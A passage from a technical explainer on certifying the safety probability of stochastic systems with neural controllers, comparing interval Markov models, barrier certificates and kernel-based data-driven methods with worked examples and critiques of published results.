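With cells of width 0.1, this adds an outward push of about 0.05 per step, or about 0.5 over ten steps, and the nearer limit is only 0.75 away. With cells of width 0.02, the push totals about 0.1 over ten steps. The true safety probability is 0.9884. Laurenti and Lahijanian report a certified probability of 0.975 for the narrow cells. For the wide cells, their table gives 0.751 and a figure caption gives 0.756. The caption is probably right, because ten rounds of the update with exact intervals also give 0.756.

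### Why hiding the exact state does no harm

The bound is sound if $V_t(x) \le u_t(i)$ for every state $x$ in cell $i$. At the last step, the two sides are equal. Suppose the inequality holds at step $t+1$, and take any safe state $x$ in cell $i$. Then

$$V_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le \sum_j \Pr(x_{t+1} \in X_j \mid x_t = x)\, u_{t+1}(j) \le u_t(i).$$

The first inequality replaces the failure probability at the exact next state with the bound for its cell. The second holds because, wherever $x$ is in the cell, the true transition probabilities from $x$ add up to 1 and lie in their intervals, so they are among the candidates in the maximum.

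This argument holds even though the sequence of cells that a system visits is generally not Markov, including when the underlying state is. For example, a random walk that has just entered a cell from below is more likely to be in the lower part of that cell, so the previous cell helps predict the next one. An ordinary Markov chain on the cells would ignore this and could overestimate or underestimate the safety probability. The interval model avoids this problem because it covers every position in the cell, whatever the history. The state itself must still be Markov, or the first equality fails.

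Badings describes the maximum as the choice of an imaginary opponent, known in the literature as nature. Over a finite horizon, nature may choose a different distribution at every step. In the standard theory, it may also choose independently for each cell, an assumption called rectangularity. This independence allows the recursion to treat the cells one at a time, and most problems become NP-hard without it.

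It also makes some bounds looser than necessary. If the intervals have to cover the drone of uncertain mass from the first section, nature can make the drone heavy in one cell and light in the next. The bound is still sound, but part of the failure probability may come from runs that no drone of fixed mass could produce.

Replacing every maximum in the recursion with a minimum gives a lower bound on the failure probability, and therefore an upper bound on the safety probability. The gap between the two safety bounds shows how much the result could still improve with smaller cells. A barrier certificate doesn't show this, because a low safety bound could come from either a poor barrier or a dangerous controller.

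### Smaller cells and more of them

As the cells shrink, the states inside each one have increasingly similar transition probabilities, so the intervals narrow and the worst-case distribution approaches the true one. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the bound converges to the true safety probability if the safe set is a bounded box divided into equal cells and the transition probabilities change at a limited rate with the state. In their argument, each step adds an error at most proportional to the cell width, so the total error over a fixed horizon goes to zero as the cells shrink. In the random walk, making the cells five times narrower reduces the gap between the bound and the true probability from 0.232 to 0.013.

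A controller that switches between a few distinct actions can violate the condition on the rate of change, because the transition probabilities may jump at the boundary between two actions. A cell that straddles the boundary has to allow for both actions, however small it is, although such cells take up less of the safe set as the cells shrink.

The main obstacle is the number of cells. Cells of width 0.02 divide the range from −1 to 1 into 100 pieces. The same width requires 10,000 cells with two state variables and a trillion with six. The model must also store a probability interval for every pair of cells between which a move is possible.

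Gracia and Lahijanian measured this growth on a model of room heating with a fixed controller and twelve divisions per room. Two rooms needed 144 safe cells, three needed 1,728 and four needed 20,736. The memory for the interval model rose from about 60 kilobytes to 200 megabytes. The bound also weakened with each added room. The average certified probability of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe temperatures fell from 0.974 to 0.928 and then 0.857, although nearly every simulated run succeeded.

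### Adding a neural controller

The transition probabilities depend on the controller's action, so the engineer has to know what the network might do anywhere in a cell. A verification tool can establish this for the whole cell, but testing sample points cannot, because the network could behave differently between them. If the network's output is continuous, the tool returns bounds on it over the cell, such as the linear bounds that Mazouz and colleagues used for barriers. The probability intervals then have to hold for every output within those bounds.

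If the network chooses from a short list of actions, the tool finds the set $A_i$ of all actions that the network can take somewhere in cell $i$. The model then assumes the worst of them:

$$u_t(i) = \max_{a \in A_i} \max_p \sum_j p_j\, u_{t+1}(j),$$

where the intervals for $p$ now depend on $a$. Suppose the figures in the three-cell example belong to one action, and a second action has a worst-case failure probability of 0.2. If the network takes the second action anywhere in the cell, even in one small corner, the bound for the entire cell rises from 0.114 to 0.2. An engineer who is still designing the controller would take the minimum over actions instead, since the choice is then the engineer's own.

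In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to aircraft collision avoidance. Their networks give vertical advice to a pilot, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The networks are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their advice in a large table. Replacing the table with networks cuts storage by a factor of about a thousand, but an engineer can no longer inspect the advice entry by entry.

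The state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are horizontally close and the previous advisory. The previous advisory is included partly because the aircraft responds one second late, so its next movement depends on that advisory, and the model would not have the Markov property without it. There is one network for each of the nine possible previous advisories, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

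Failure means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The other aircraft takes no evasive action and accelerates up, down or not at all with equal probability. After an instruction to climb or descend, the pilot's aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time.

Katz and colleagues didn't need intervals because each step has only a few possible outcomes. For each outcome, they computed the region the aircraft could reach from anywhere in the cell and assigned the outcome's entire probability to the worst cell touching that region. The bound can therefore be loose if a cell contains several actions or if one outcome may lead to cells with very different failure values.

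To limit the first problem, they began with a single cell covering every state and split any cell in which the verification tool found more than one possible action. The program first ran the network at the corners of each cell, and if the corners gave different actions, it could split the cell without calling the tool. For the full model, this took about 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid. To limit the second problem, the program split more cells during the recursion wherever the failure values of the possible next cells differed by more than a threshold.

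These refinements were tested on a simpler version of the problem, in which the other aircraft begins each step descending at 90 feet per second. The table gives the largest failure bound over all states 40 seconds before the aircraft become horizontally close.

| Cells split according to | Number of cells | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions only | 340,000 | 1.0 |
| Also next-cell values, threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 1.0 |
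| Also next-cell values, threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| Also next-cell values, threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| As above, and differences in risk between actions | 12 million | 0.0268 |

The first row shows that the bound was still vacuous with 340,000 cells, even though the network's actions were known precisely. Nearly all the improvement came from using smaller cells in states close to a collision. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million cells.

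For the full model, the failure probability was at most 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds ahead, so the certified safety probability was at least 0.9395. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The worst case was an unusual encounter in which both aircraft were descending steeply, the other one about 660 feet below. If both began in level flight, the bound on the failure probability was 0.0473. These figures apply to the worst encounters under a deliberately pessimistic model of the pilot, and do not measure how often such encounters happen. The bounds for level flight were close to estimates from simulation. The method also revealed an error in how the team had generated the networks' advice, which they might easily have missed otherwise.

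Tools for examining a network alone have improved since then. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes verifiers that compute bounds in parallel on graphics processors and can handle large networks, but verifying a network together with nonlinear dynamics remains harder. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) similarly find that tools for checking single decisions are the most mature, and that the computation needed to model the dynamics over many steps severely limits the others. Faster network verifiers would shorten one part of the collision avoidance calculation, but they wouldn't reduce the number of cells the recursion needs.

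Another option is to change the controller so that it takes one fixed action throughout each box of inputs, as *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) does. This removes the need to bound a network's output over a region. The paper cites evidence that controllers with such coarse inputs often perform almost as well on standard control tasks. It computes which states the system can reach but does not calculate probabilities. In a robust Markov model whose cells match these boxes, each cell would have only one action, so the bound would not need a maximum over actions.

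Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, run the recursion over cells with a Bayesian neural network that predicts the next state. The network's weights have a probability distribution, which expresses uncertainty about the dynamics. The bounds apply to a process that draws new weights at every step, but a real machine has fixed dynamics that the engineer doesn't fully know. The method therefore treats lack of knowledge as new randomness at each step. Wicker and colleagues also say that the method does not yet scale to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning environments.

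*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) objects more broadly that it is unrealistic in most cases to assume a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully. Intervals address part of this objection because they account for all the information lost in the division into cells, but they do not protect against a wrong model of the dynamics. If pilots respond two seconds late instead of one, the figure of 0.0605 no longer applies, however small the cells are.

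### Sets tighter than intervals

Intervals lose some information because they limit the probability of each next cell separately. Gracia and Lahijanian illustrate this with a system whose noise falls into five equally likely slices. From a particular cell, the fifth slice always takes the system into one of two neighbouring cells, so those two must have a combined probability of at least 0.2. But neither cell is certain to receive any of it, so each has a lower limit of zero. The interval model therefore allows a distribution that gives both cells zero probability, which is impossible in the real system.

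Their remedy is to keep track of the noise slices. In terms of failure, the update becomes

$$u_t(i) = \sum_c \Pr(c)\, \max_{j \in R(i,c)} u_{t+1}(j),$$

where $R(i,c)$ is the set of cells that the system can reach from cell $i$ when the noise falls in slice $c$. This is the rule that Katz and colleagues used for a finite list of outcomes, extended to continuous noise. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that it never gives a looser bound than intervals computed from the same cells and slices.

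The gain can be large. With four heated rooms, the average certified probability rose from 0.857 to 0.975, although the calculation took about seven minutes instead of one and used nearly three times the memory. For a simulated vehicle with three state variables and 27,000 cells, the average rose from 0.479 to 0.707, while about nine in ten simulated runs succeeded. In that example, the method also chose the controller. The random walk would gain almost nothing, because the distribution obtained from its exact intervals is already one that the walk can have.

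### Barriers and cells compared

Laurenti and Lahijanian show that barrier certificates and robust Markov models both approximate the recursion for $V_t$ from above. A barrier starts with a function at least as large as $V_T$ and adds $\beta$ in place of each backward step. A robust Markov model starts with $V_T$ itself and, at each step, rounds the result up to a single value per cell.

If the values of a piecewise constant barrier may change from step to step and $\beta$ is zero, the value of each safe cell at step $t$ must be at least the worst expected value at step $t+1$. The smallest values that satisfy this are $u_t(i)$, so a robust Markov model computes the best time-varying barrier that is constant on each cell.

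On the random walk, neither method is better in every case.

| Method | Certified safety probability |
|---|---|
| Cells of width 0.1 | 0.756 |
| Barrier $x^2$ | 0.8375 |
| Best published polynomial barrier | 0.8386 |
| Barrier $\cosh(7.6x)/\cosh(7.6)$, rise proportional to its value | 0.938 |
| Cells of width 0.02 | 0.975 |
| True safety probability | 0.9884 |

The coarse grid gives a worse bound than even the simple barrier $x^2$, but the fine grid gives a better bound than every barrier in the table, and the bounds from still finer grids would approach the true value. Barriers with a constant $\beta$ are not guaranteed to approach it, and for this walk they cannot give a bound better than about 0.87.

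The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. A robust Markov model requires solving one small linear program for each safe cell at each step, or a thousand for the fine grid. Each is easy to solve, and a computer can handle all the cells of one step in parallel. The established Markov model analysis programs PRISM and Storm both support interval models. A barrier requires solving only one optimisation problem. When the dynamics are polynomial, that problem is often convex and requires no cells. This advantage shrinks with a neural controller, because the barrier methods in the previous section also divide the state space to bound the network.

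Robust Markov models are also easier than barrier certificates to extend to complicated tasks, such as visiting several places in a set order while avoiding obstacles. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that these tasks reduce to safety and reachability problems on a finite model, and that only a few studies have attempted them with barriers.

Both methods require more computation as the number of variables grows. For polynomial barriers, the number of coefficients rises steeply with the number of variables, and checking a neural barrier takes exponentially more work in the worst case. Piecewise constant barriers need cells, just as robust Markov models do. The 128,000 cells used for the eight-variable quadrotor in the previous section give only four or five intervals per variable.

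## Replacing an unknown model with one-step data

Barrier certificates and robust Markov models both need the transition kernel, but for many machines nobody can write it down. An engineer may have only recorded transitions, which are pairs $(x_i, x_i^+)$ of a state and the state one step later. These pairs alone establish nothing about unvisited states, so every method that uses them adds an assumption, usually as a number the engineer has to supply. If that number is wrong, the certificate can be false.

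### Counting transitions

In the easiest case, only the noise is unknown. Suppose the engineer knows that the random walk adds an independent step to its position, but not how the steps are distributed, and has recorded 1,000 of them. To bound the probability of moving from one cell to another, the engineer applies each recorded step to every state in the first cell. The share of steps that move at least one state into the target cell estimates the upper limit, and the share that move every state there estimates the lower limit. A standard confidence interval for a proportion then raises the upper limit and reduces the lower one to allow for an unlucky sample. The confidence level in the drone example of Badings and colleagues comes from such intervals.

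All the intervals have to hold at once. With cells of width 0.1, there are 20 safe cells and 21 destinations, which makes 420 intervals and 840 limits. For an overall confidence of 0.99, a failure probability of at most 0.01/840 for each limit is enough. This widens the intervals only slightly, because their width depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm.

Rare events require more data. From the cell between 0.2 and 0.3, the walk leaves the safe set only if a step exceeds 0.7, which is seven standard deviations, so the record will almost certainly contain no such step. An event of probability $p$ is absent from 1,000 samples with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 0.01/840 only when $p$ reaches about 0.011. The upper limit is therefore 1.1 per cent, although the true probability is around one in a trillion. The robust model allows that 1.1 per cent at every step,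 so the certified probability over ten steps can't exceed about 0.89. With 100,000 recorded steps, this maximum rises to 0.999.

If the dynamics are unknown as well, the engineer can only count how many recorded transitions went from one cell to another. These counts estimate the average transition probability over the states in the first cell, but the interval has to contain the probability for every state in that cell. As the previous section showed, the walk moves from the cell between 0.2 and 0.3 to the next cell outward with probability 0.136 from 0.2 and 0.341 from 0.3. If the starting states are spread evenly over the cell, the observed share settles near 0.24. More data narrows the interval around 0.24 until it excludes the true probabilities at both edges.

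To fix this, the engineer needs an upper bound on how fast the transition probability changes with the state. Here the steepest rate is about 2.2 per unit of distance, so widening the interval by 0.22 in each direction covers the whole cell. If the engineer supplies too low a rate, they cannot detect the mistake from the counts alone, however much data they collect.

### A ball around the recorded noise

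A confidence interval protects against an unlucky sample from a fixed distribution, but not against the distribution changing before the system runs, for instance if the engineer recorded the wind in spring and the drone flies in autumn. One way to cover both is to consider every distribution within a certain distance of the recorded one.

The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The ball is centered on the distribution that gives each recorded step equal probability. If its radius is $r$, it contains every distribution that can be made by moving this mass an average distance of at most $r$. The worst-case update then allows any noise distribution in the ball.

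For the random walk, moving one per cent of the sand by 0.5 gives a distance of $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$. A ball of radius 0.005 therefore includes a distribution in which one step in a hundred goes 0.5 further out than in the records, and another with a steady drift of 0.005 per step, as a light wind might cause throughout a run. Using the ball doesn't require deciding which is more likely.

Part of the radius covers sampling error, which shrinks slowly if the noise has many components. In more than two dimensions, the typical distance between the recorded and true distributions falls like $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $n$ the dimension. With six noise variables, halving this distance takes 64 times as much data. The rest of the radius covers changes between runs. The engineer cannot tell from a single day's data how large these changes may be, and has to collect data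 under many conditions or judge their size. The certificate no longer holds if conditions change by more than the radius allows.

### Barrier conditions at sampled states

Only one of the four conditions for a barrier certificate, the limit on the expected rise of $B$, depends on the unknown dynamics. A scenario program imposes that condition at finitely many sampled states and chooses the barrier by convex optimisation. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues published a method of this type in 2024 for stochastic systems with fully unknown dynamics. Such a method still has to account for the states between the samples and for the unknown expected value at each sampled state.

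A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it can bound the barrier's expected rise between sampled states. For the random walk with barrier $x^2$, suppose the engineer knows only that shifting the present state by some distance shifts the next state by at most as much. Both $x^2$ and its expected next value then change at a rate of at most about 2 on the safe set, so the expected rise changes at a rate of at most about 4. If every state is within 0.00025 of a sample, the rise between samples exceeds the largest sampled rise by at most 0.001, which lowers the certified safety probability by at most 0.01 over ten steps. Covering the interval from −1 to 1 this closely takes 4,000 samples spaced 0.0005 apart, and a grid with the same spacing in two state variables takes 16 million. The expected rise is actually 0.01 everywhere, so one sampled state would be enough if the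 engineer knew that the rise was constant.

To estimate the expected value at a sampled state, the method repeats the step from that state and averages the results. Near the limits of the safe set, the next value of $x^2$ has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so reaching a standard error of 0.001 takes 40,000 repetitions. A simulator can return to the same state that often, but a real machine usually can't. Casablanca and colleagues describe the datasets the method needs as exponentially large.

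The Lipschitz constant is also hard to justify. In *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026) point out that it depends on the dynamics, which the scenario method treats as unknown, and they see no clear way to establish it rigorously. Soudjani also helped develop the scenario method. Estimates from data tend to be too low, because the slope between two points of a function never exceeds its Lipschitz constant and is often smaller. If the constant is too low, a controller whose output changes sharply between two sampled states can violate the barrier condition there even though every sampled state passes.

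### Conditional mean embeddings

The scenario method learns about each sampled state separately. A conditional mean embedding pools the data, so that transitions from nearby states all contribute to an estimate and nobody has to repeat a step from the same state. It rests on a kernel, here a function that measures how similar two states are and has nothing to do with the transition kernel. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

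$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical states and falls toward 0 with distance. The length $\ell$ determines how far a data point's influence reaches.

Each state $x$ corresponds to a function $k(\cdot, x)$, a bump centred at $x$. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, form a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or feature space. It has an inner product with the property

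$$\langle g, k(\cdot, x) \rangle = g(x),$$

so evaluating a function at a state amounts to taking an inner product with that state's bump. The inner product also gives each function a norm $\|g\|$, which is large for functions that are tall or change quickly.

Now average the bumps of all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,k(\cdot, x^+) \mid x\,].$$

This is the conditional mean embedding. Because inner products are linear, $\langle g, \mu(x) \rangle$ equals $\mathbb{E}[g(x^+) \mid x]$ for every $g$ in the feature space. Learning $\mu$ therefore gives the expected next value of all those functions.

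Learning it is a regression problem in which the inputs are the recorded states and the outputs are the bumps of the states that followed. The method picks the $\mu$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| k(\cdot, x_i^+) - \mu(x_i) \big\|^2 + \lambda \|\mu\|^2.$$

The first term rewards a close fit to the data. The second penalises complicated answers, with a strength $\lambda$ that the user chooses. The best $\mu$ has the form $\sum_j k(x, x_j)\, c_j$, where each coefficient $c_j$ is itself a function. Substituting this form into the problem gives a set of linear equations, whose solution is

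$$\hat\mu(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\, k(\cdot, x_i^+), \qquad w(x) = (K + N\lambda I)^{-1} k(x).$$

Here $K$ is the table of similarities $k(x_i, x_j)$ between the recorded states, $I$ is the identity matrix and $k(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and each recorded state. Taking the inner product with $g$ yields

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x^+) \mid x] \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\, g(x_i^+).$$

The estimate is a weighted sum of the values of $g$ at the recorded next states. The vector $k(x)$ gives more influence to data from states similar to $x$, and the inverse matrix stops near-duplicates from counting twice. The weights do not depend on $g$, so the engineer can reuse them for any barrier, for the failure probabilities $V_{t+1}$, or for labels that record whether a whole run stayed safe.

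### Three transitions by hand

Suppose someone has recorded three transitions of the random walk, from −0.5 to −0.4, from 0 to −0.1 and from 0.5 to 0.6. Take $\ell = 0.5$ and $N\lambda = 0.1$. The similarity is $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ between neighbouring recorded states and $e^{-2} = 0.135$ between the outer two, so

$$K + N\lambda I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.607 & 0.135 \\ 0.607 & 1.1 & 0.607 \\ 0.135 & 0.607 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

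To estimate the expected next value of $x^2$ from the state 0.25, we also need that state's similarities to the three recorded states. These similarities are 0.325, 0.882 and 0.882. Solving the three equations gives the weights in the table, which also shows the result for a walk at 1, the edge of the safe set.

| Recorded state | Next state | $x^2$ at next state | Weight from 0.25 | Weight from 1 |
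|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.16 | −0.083 | 0.105 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.575 | −0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.496 | 0.722 |
| Sum of weights | | | 0.988 | 0.494 |
| Estimated expected value | | | 0.171 | 0.273 |
| True expected value | | | 0.0725 | 1.01 |

Some of the weights are negative, and they need not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. The estimate from 0.25 is too high, mainly because the only transition recorded on that side happened to go outward. More data would correct this.

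The error at 1 is more dangerous. The nearest recorded state is 0.5 away, so the weights add up to only about a half, and the estimate of 0.273 is far below the true value of 1.01. Anyone basing a barrier certificate on this estimate would conclude that $x^2$ falls by 0.73 in expectation at the edge of the safe set, when it rises by 0.01. Further from the data, the weights approach zero and so does the estimate. Since low values of a barrier indicate safety, states without data look safe unless something else in the method corrects for this.

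### The recursion on recorded states

Thorpe and Oishi (2019), in *Model-Free Stochastic Reachability Using Kernel Distribution Embeddings*, put these weights into the dynamic programming recursion for the probability of staying in the safe set and ending in a target set. At each step backward, they replace the expectation with the weighted sum over the recorded next states. The recursion uses its values only at those $N$ states, so each step multiplies a table of weights by a list of $N$ numbers and requires no grid over the state space.

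One test used a simple model with a position and a velocity, Gaussian noise and no control input. With 1,024 transitions and a horizon of three steps, the estimated probabilities were within 0.074 of those from a grid computation. The method took 0.43 seconds for 10,201 starting states, compared with about 32 seconds for the grid. It took 0.48 seconds for a spacecraft docking over five steps, with four state variables and 883 transitions.

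They set the regularisation parameter $\lambda$ to 1, so $N\lambda$ is 1,024 and outweighs the similarities in $K$. The weights are then almost proportional to $k(x)$, and a normalising constant rescales them. In effect, the method averages what happened to nearby states, which avoids the shrinking sums in the table above but blurs sharp changes.

Thorpe and Oishi also tested their method on a system with 10,000 state variables, where the computation took about 31 seconds for one starting state. No other method could supply a reference value, so the test measured computing time but not accuracy. The time grows slowly with the dimension because the kernel uses only distances between states. They acknowledge that the number of transitions needed to describe the dynamics still grows with the dimension, and suggest sampling only around the states of interest.

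The estimate can be 0.074 too high, so it does not certify safety. Thorpe and Oishi prove that the error converges to zero as the data grow, and that errors from successive steps add up to at most $T$ times the one-step error, but they don't say how many transitions are enough. Their proof also multiplies the error in the embedding by the norm of the success probability as a function of the state. That function jumps to zero at the edge of the safe set, while every function in the Gaussian kernel's feature space is smooth, so the norm is infinite for the kernel they used and this part of the proof fails. Later finite-sample bounds for the recursion depend on the state and action, so they are tighter where observations are dense. One test applied them to a pendulum with a neural controller.

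### A barrier with a margin for error

A barrier function avoids the problem of the jump because the engineer can choose a smooth one. Schön and colleagues search for a barrier in the feature space and require its condition to hold for every embedding in an ambiguity set, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the estimate $\hat\mu$.

No one has to check them individually. If $\mu$ is in the ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

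$$\big|\langle B, \mu(x) - \hat\mu(x) \rangle\big| \le \|B\|\, \|\mu(x) - \hat\mu(x)\| \le \varepsilon\, \|B\| \sqrt{k(x,x)},$$

so it is enough that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x) B(x_i^+) + \varepsilon \bar B \sqrt{k(x,x)} \le B(x) + \beta$$

at every state, where $\bar B$ is any upper limit on the norm of $B$. If the other barrier conditions hold too, the safety probability is at least $1 - (\eta + \beta T)$, with the same confidence that the true embedding is in the ball. In the three-point example, the margin would have to be at least 0.74 to correct the estimate at the edge of the safe set.

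The condition still has to hold at infinitely many states. Schön and colleagues build $B$ from a fixed number of sine and cosine waves, which makes every condition linear in the coefficients and the search a linear program. They check the conditions on a lattice of states. A sum of waves with limited frequencies can't rise far between closely spaced points, and a known theorem bounds the rise, so the engineer doesn't need to supply a Lipschitz constant for the barrier. For a two-variable system with 520 lattice points per axis, the bound widens the range of values on the lattice by only about 2 per cent. However, the number of lattice points still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

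The norm limit $\bar B$ is easy to get right, because the engineer can compute the norm of the finished barrier and reject the barrier if its norm exceeds the limit. The radius is much harder, and Schön and colleagues assume that the engineer already knows one that contains the true embedding with the stated confidence. Formulas for the radius exist, but Schön and colleagues say they are so conservative that people often choose it by hand. The confidence level is then an assumption that no calculation from the data supports.

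The radius must cover both sampling error and the pull toward zero that comes from regularisation and sparse data. The theorem also assumes that the true embedding is in the space of functions the method can learn. With a Gaussian kernel, all functions in that space are smooth, but a neural network controller made of $\max(0, z)$ neurons has kinks. The closed loop generally inherits them, and the assumption then fails, strictly speaking. The method can often still approximate the closed loop well, but the theorem doesn't cover the remaining error. The linear program adds another error by replacing the weighted sum with a limited number of waves. Schön and colleagues leave the size of this error as an open problem.

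If the radius is too small, the linear program still returns a barrier and a probability without warning, but the probability may be too high.

A large radius soon makes the bound useless. From the state where $B$ is lowest, the system can't move anywhere lower as long as it stays in the modelled region, so the expected change in $B$ is at least zero. If the estimate is accurate, $\beta$ must therefore be at least as large as the margin. The bound subtracts $\beta$ once for every step, so over five steps a margin above 0.2 subtracts more than 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

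The same weights can also give the transition probabilities of a finite model. The probability of landing in a cell is the expected value of a function that is 1 on the cell and 0 elsewhere, so the estimate is the total weight of the transitions that ended there. Schön and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Romao, Hota and Abate that uses embeddings to build such a model for control. With a Gaussian kernel, however, the margin above does not apply directly, because a function that jumps at the border of a cell has no finite norm.

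### Certified probabilities from a thousand transitions

The LUCID tool of Casablanca and colleagues implements this method for a given controller. The table combines their results with those of Schön and colleagues, who used the same software. Each certificate used 1,000 simulated transitions.

| System | State variables | Steps | Radius $\varepsilon$ | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
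| Linear system | 1 | 15 | 0 | 0.931 |
| System with exponential and sine terms | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.632 |
| System with a cubic term | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.516 |
| Cubic system, barrier with 71 coefficients | 2 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.363 |
| Cubic system, barrier with 199 coefficients | 2 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| Car with neural controller | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.537 |
| Car with neural controller | 3 | 5 | 0.021 | 0.051 |

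With a radius of zero, the barrier condition has no margin, and the bound applies only to the process that the estimate describes. Both papers state this. For the linear system, Casablanca and colleagues also confirmed the barrier with a solver that had access to the true dynamics, which an engineer with only data could not do.

The choice of settings adds to the uncertainty. Casablanca and colleagues list ten combinations of kernel lengths, wave counts and other settings for the linear system, with certified probabilities from 0.749 to 0.931, and report the highest as the main result. For the system with exponential and sine terms, 21 combinations gave probabilities from 0.447 to 0.632. Because the bounds include no margin for error, choosing the highest favours settings whose errors happen to make the system look safe. It would be harmless if every bound were sound.

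The bounds in the table are nonetheless probably all sound, because the systems are much safer than the certificates guarantee. The linear system halves its state at each step and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. From the worst starting state, 0.5, reaching the unsafe states at 0.9 in one step would take noise of 6.5 standard deviations, so the true safety probability is almost exactly 1. For the cubic system, Schön and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations from one starting state and estimated a safety probability between 0.85 and 0.88.

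The car is the only example with a neural controller, a network with two layers of 200 neurons that steers it past a slower vehicle. Schön and colleagues give a speed of 1 and a time step of 0.5, so the car covers about 2.5 units in five steps. Casablanca and colleagues start it at least 5 units from the edge of the road and 37 from the vehicle ahead. Noise moves it by only about 0.01 units per step. If both descriptions are of the same setup, no steering could cause a failure within those five steps, and the true safety probability is practically 1 for any controller. The certificate of 0.537, which took about an hour and a half to compute, therefore shows how loose the method is and little about the network.

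With a radius of 0.021, the margin for the car is 0.897 per step, far above the 0.2 that five steps allow. The linear program still certified a safety probability of 0.051. This is possible only if, at the barrier's lowest state, the estimate is at least 0.7 below the true expected value. The theorem allows an error this large because it is within the margin, but with a more accurate estimate and the same radius, the program would have certified nothing.

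The theory also assumes independent transitions from states drawn uniformly over the whole state space, including the unsafe part. A simulator can provide these, but a real car can't safely be placed at random positions across a road and its obstacles. Schön and colleagues expect the guarantees to extend to data from ordinary runs if a smaller effective sample size replaces $N$, but they do not develop this.

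### Learning a controller and its barrier together

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) applies kernel barriers to much larger systems. Its algorithm trains a neural controller by trial and error and regularly fits a barrier to the transitions collected so far. It fits the barrier by labelling states as safe or unsafe and fitting a weighted sum of kernel functions to the labels. When the system enters an unsafe state during training, the algorithm fits a linear model to the last 500 transitions and uses it to find the smallest change to the controller's action that should return the system to safety.

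The table lists their certified probabilities, the number of transitions used for each barrier, and the average safety cost per test run. The horizon is a full episode, which is 200 steps for the pendulum and about 1,000 for the others.

| Simulated system | State variables | Transitions | Certified probability | Cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 500 | 0.643 | 7.8 |
| Car on a hill | 2 | 500 | 0.572 | 18.2 |
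| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 2,000 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Hopper | 11 | 2,000 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Walker | 17 | 2,000 | 0.915 | 0 |
| Ant | 27 | 2,000 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 2,000 | 0.872 | 0 |

The published derivation does not support these certificates, which would cover longer horizons and more variables than any others in this section. The barrier condition has to hold at every state, so $\beta$ must be the largest value that any state requires, but the paper's formula takes the smallest. If the code follows the formula, the certificate covers only the state where the condition is easiest to meet.

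The radius has problems too. Majumdar and colleagues take its formula from a 2022 paper on chance-constrained optimisation, and Schön and colleagues say that paper's approach is for ordinary embeddings, which represent a single distribution. A conditional embedding represents a different distribution for every state, and only data near a state help much in estimating its distribution. The formula also uses natural logarithms, but the reported radius matches a logarithm to base 10. For 2,000 transitions and a failure probability of $10^{-5}$, this gives a radius of 0.093 instead of 0.13. Even if the formula applied, the smaller radius would support a confidence of about 99.3 per cent, not 99.999 per cent.

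Either radius is far too large for a horizon of 1,000 steps. With this kernel, a barrier's norm is at least its highest value, so the margin is at least 0.093 on a scale where unsafe states start at 1. By the argument about the barrier's lowest state, $\beta$ would then have to be at least 0.093 with an accurate estimate, but the hopper's certificate of 0.958 allows at most 0.000042 per step. By the paper's radius formula, even a bound just above zero would take more than 30 million transitions.

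The test runs are better evidence about these controllers. Five of the seven had no safety cost, and their rewards mostly matched or exceeded those of the standard methods in the comparison. Majumdar and colleagues also say that if the kernel is not expressive enough, the guarantee applies to the best approximation of the dynamics within the feature space. A humanoid robot's motion is not smooth when its feet strike the ground, so the approximation could differ greatly from the simulated robot.

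## Why step-by-step bounds weaken over long horizons

A certified safety probability usually falls as the horizon $T$ grows. Part of the fall is real, because a system that faces some risk at every step is more likely to fail over more steps. The rest comes from the method. For the random walk from 0.25, the barrier $x^2$ certifies a safety probability of $1 - (0.0625 + 0.01T)$, which drops to zero by step 94, when the true probability that the walk has stayed safe is still about 42 per cent.

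### How fast safety really falls

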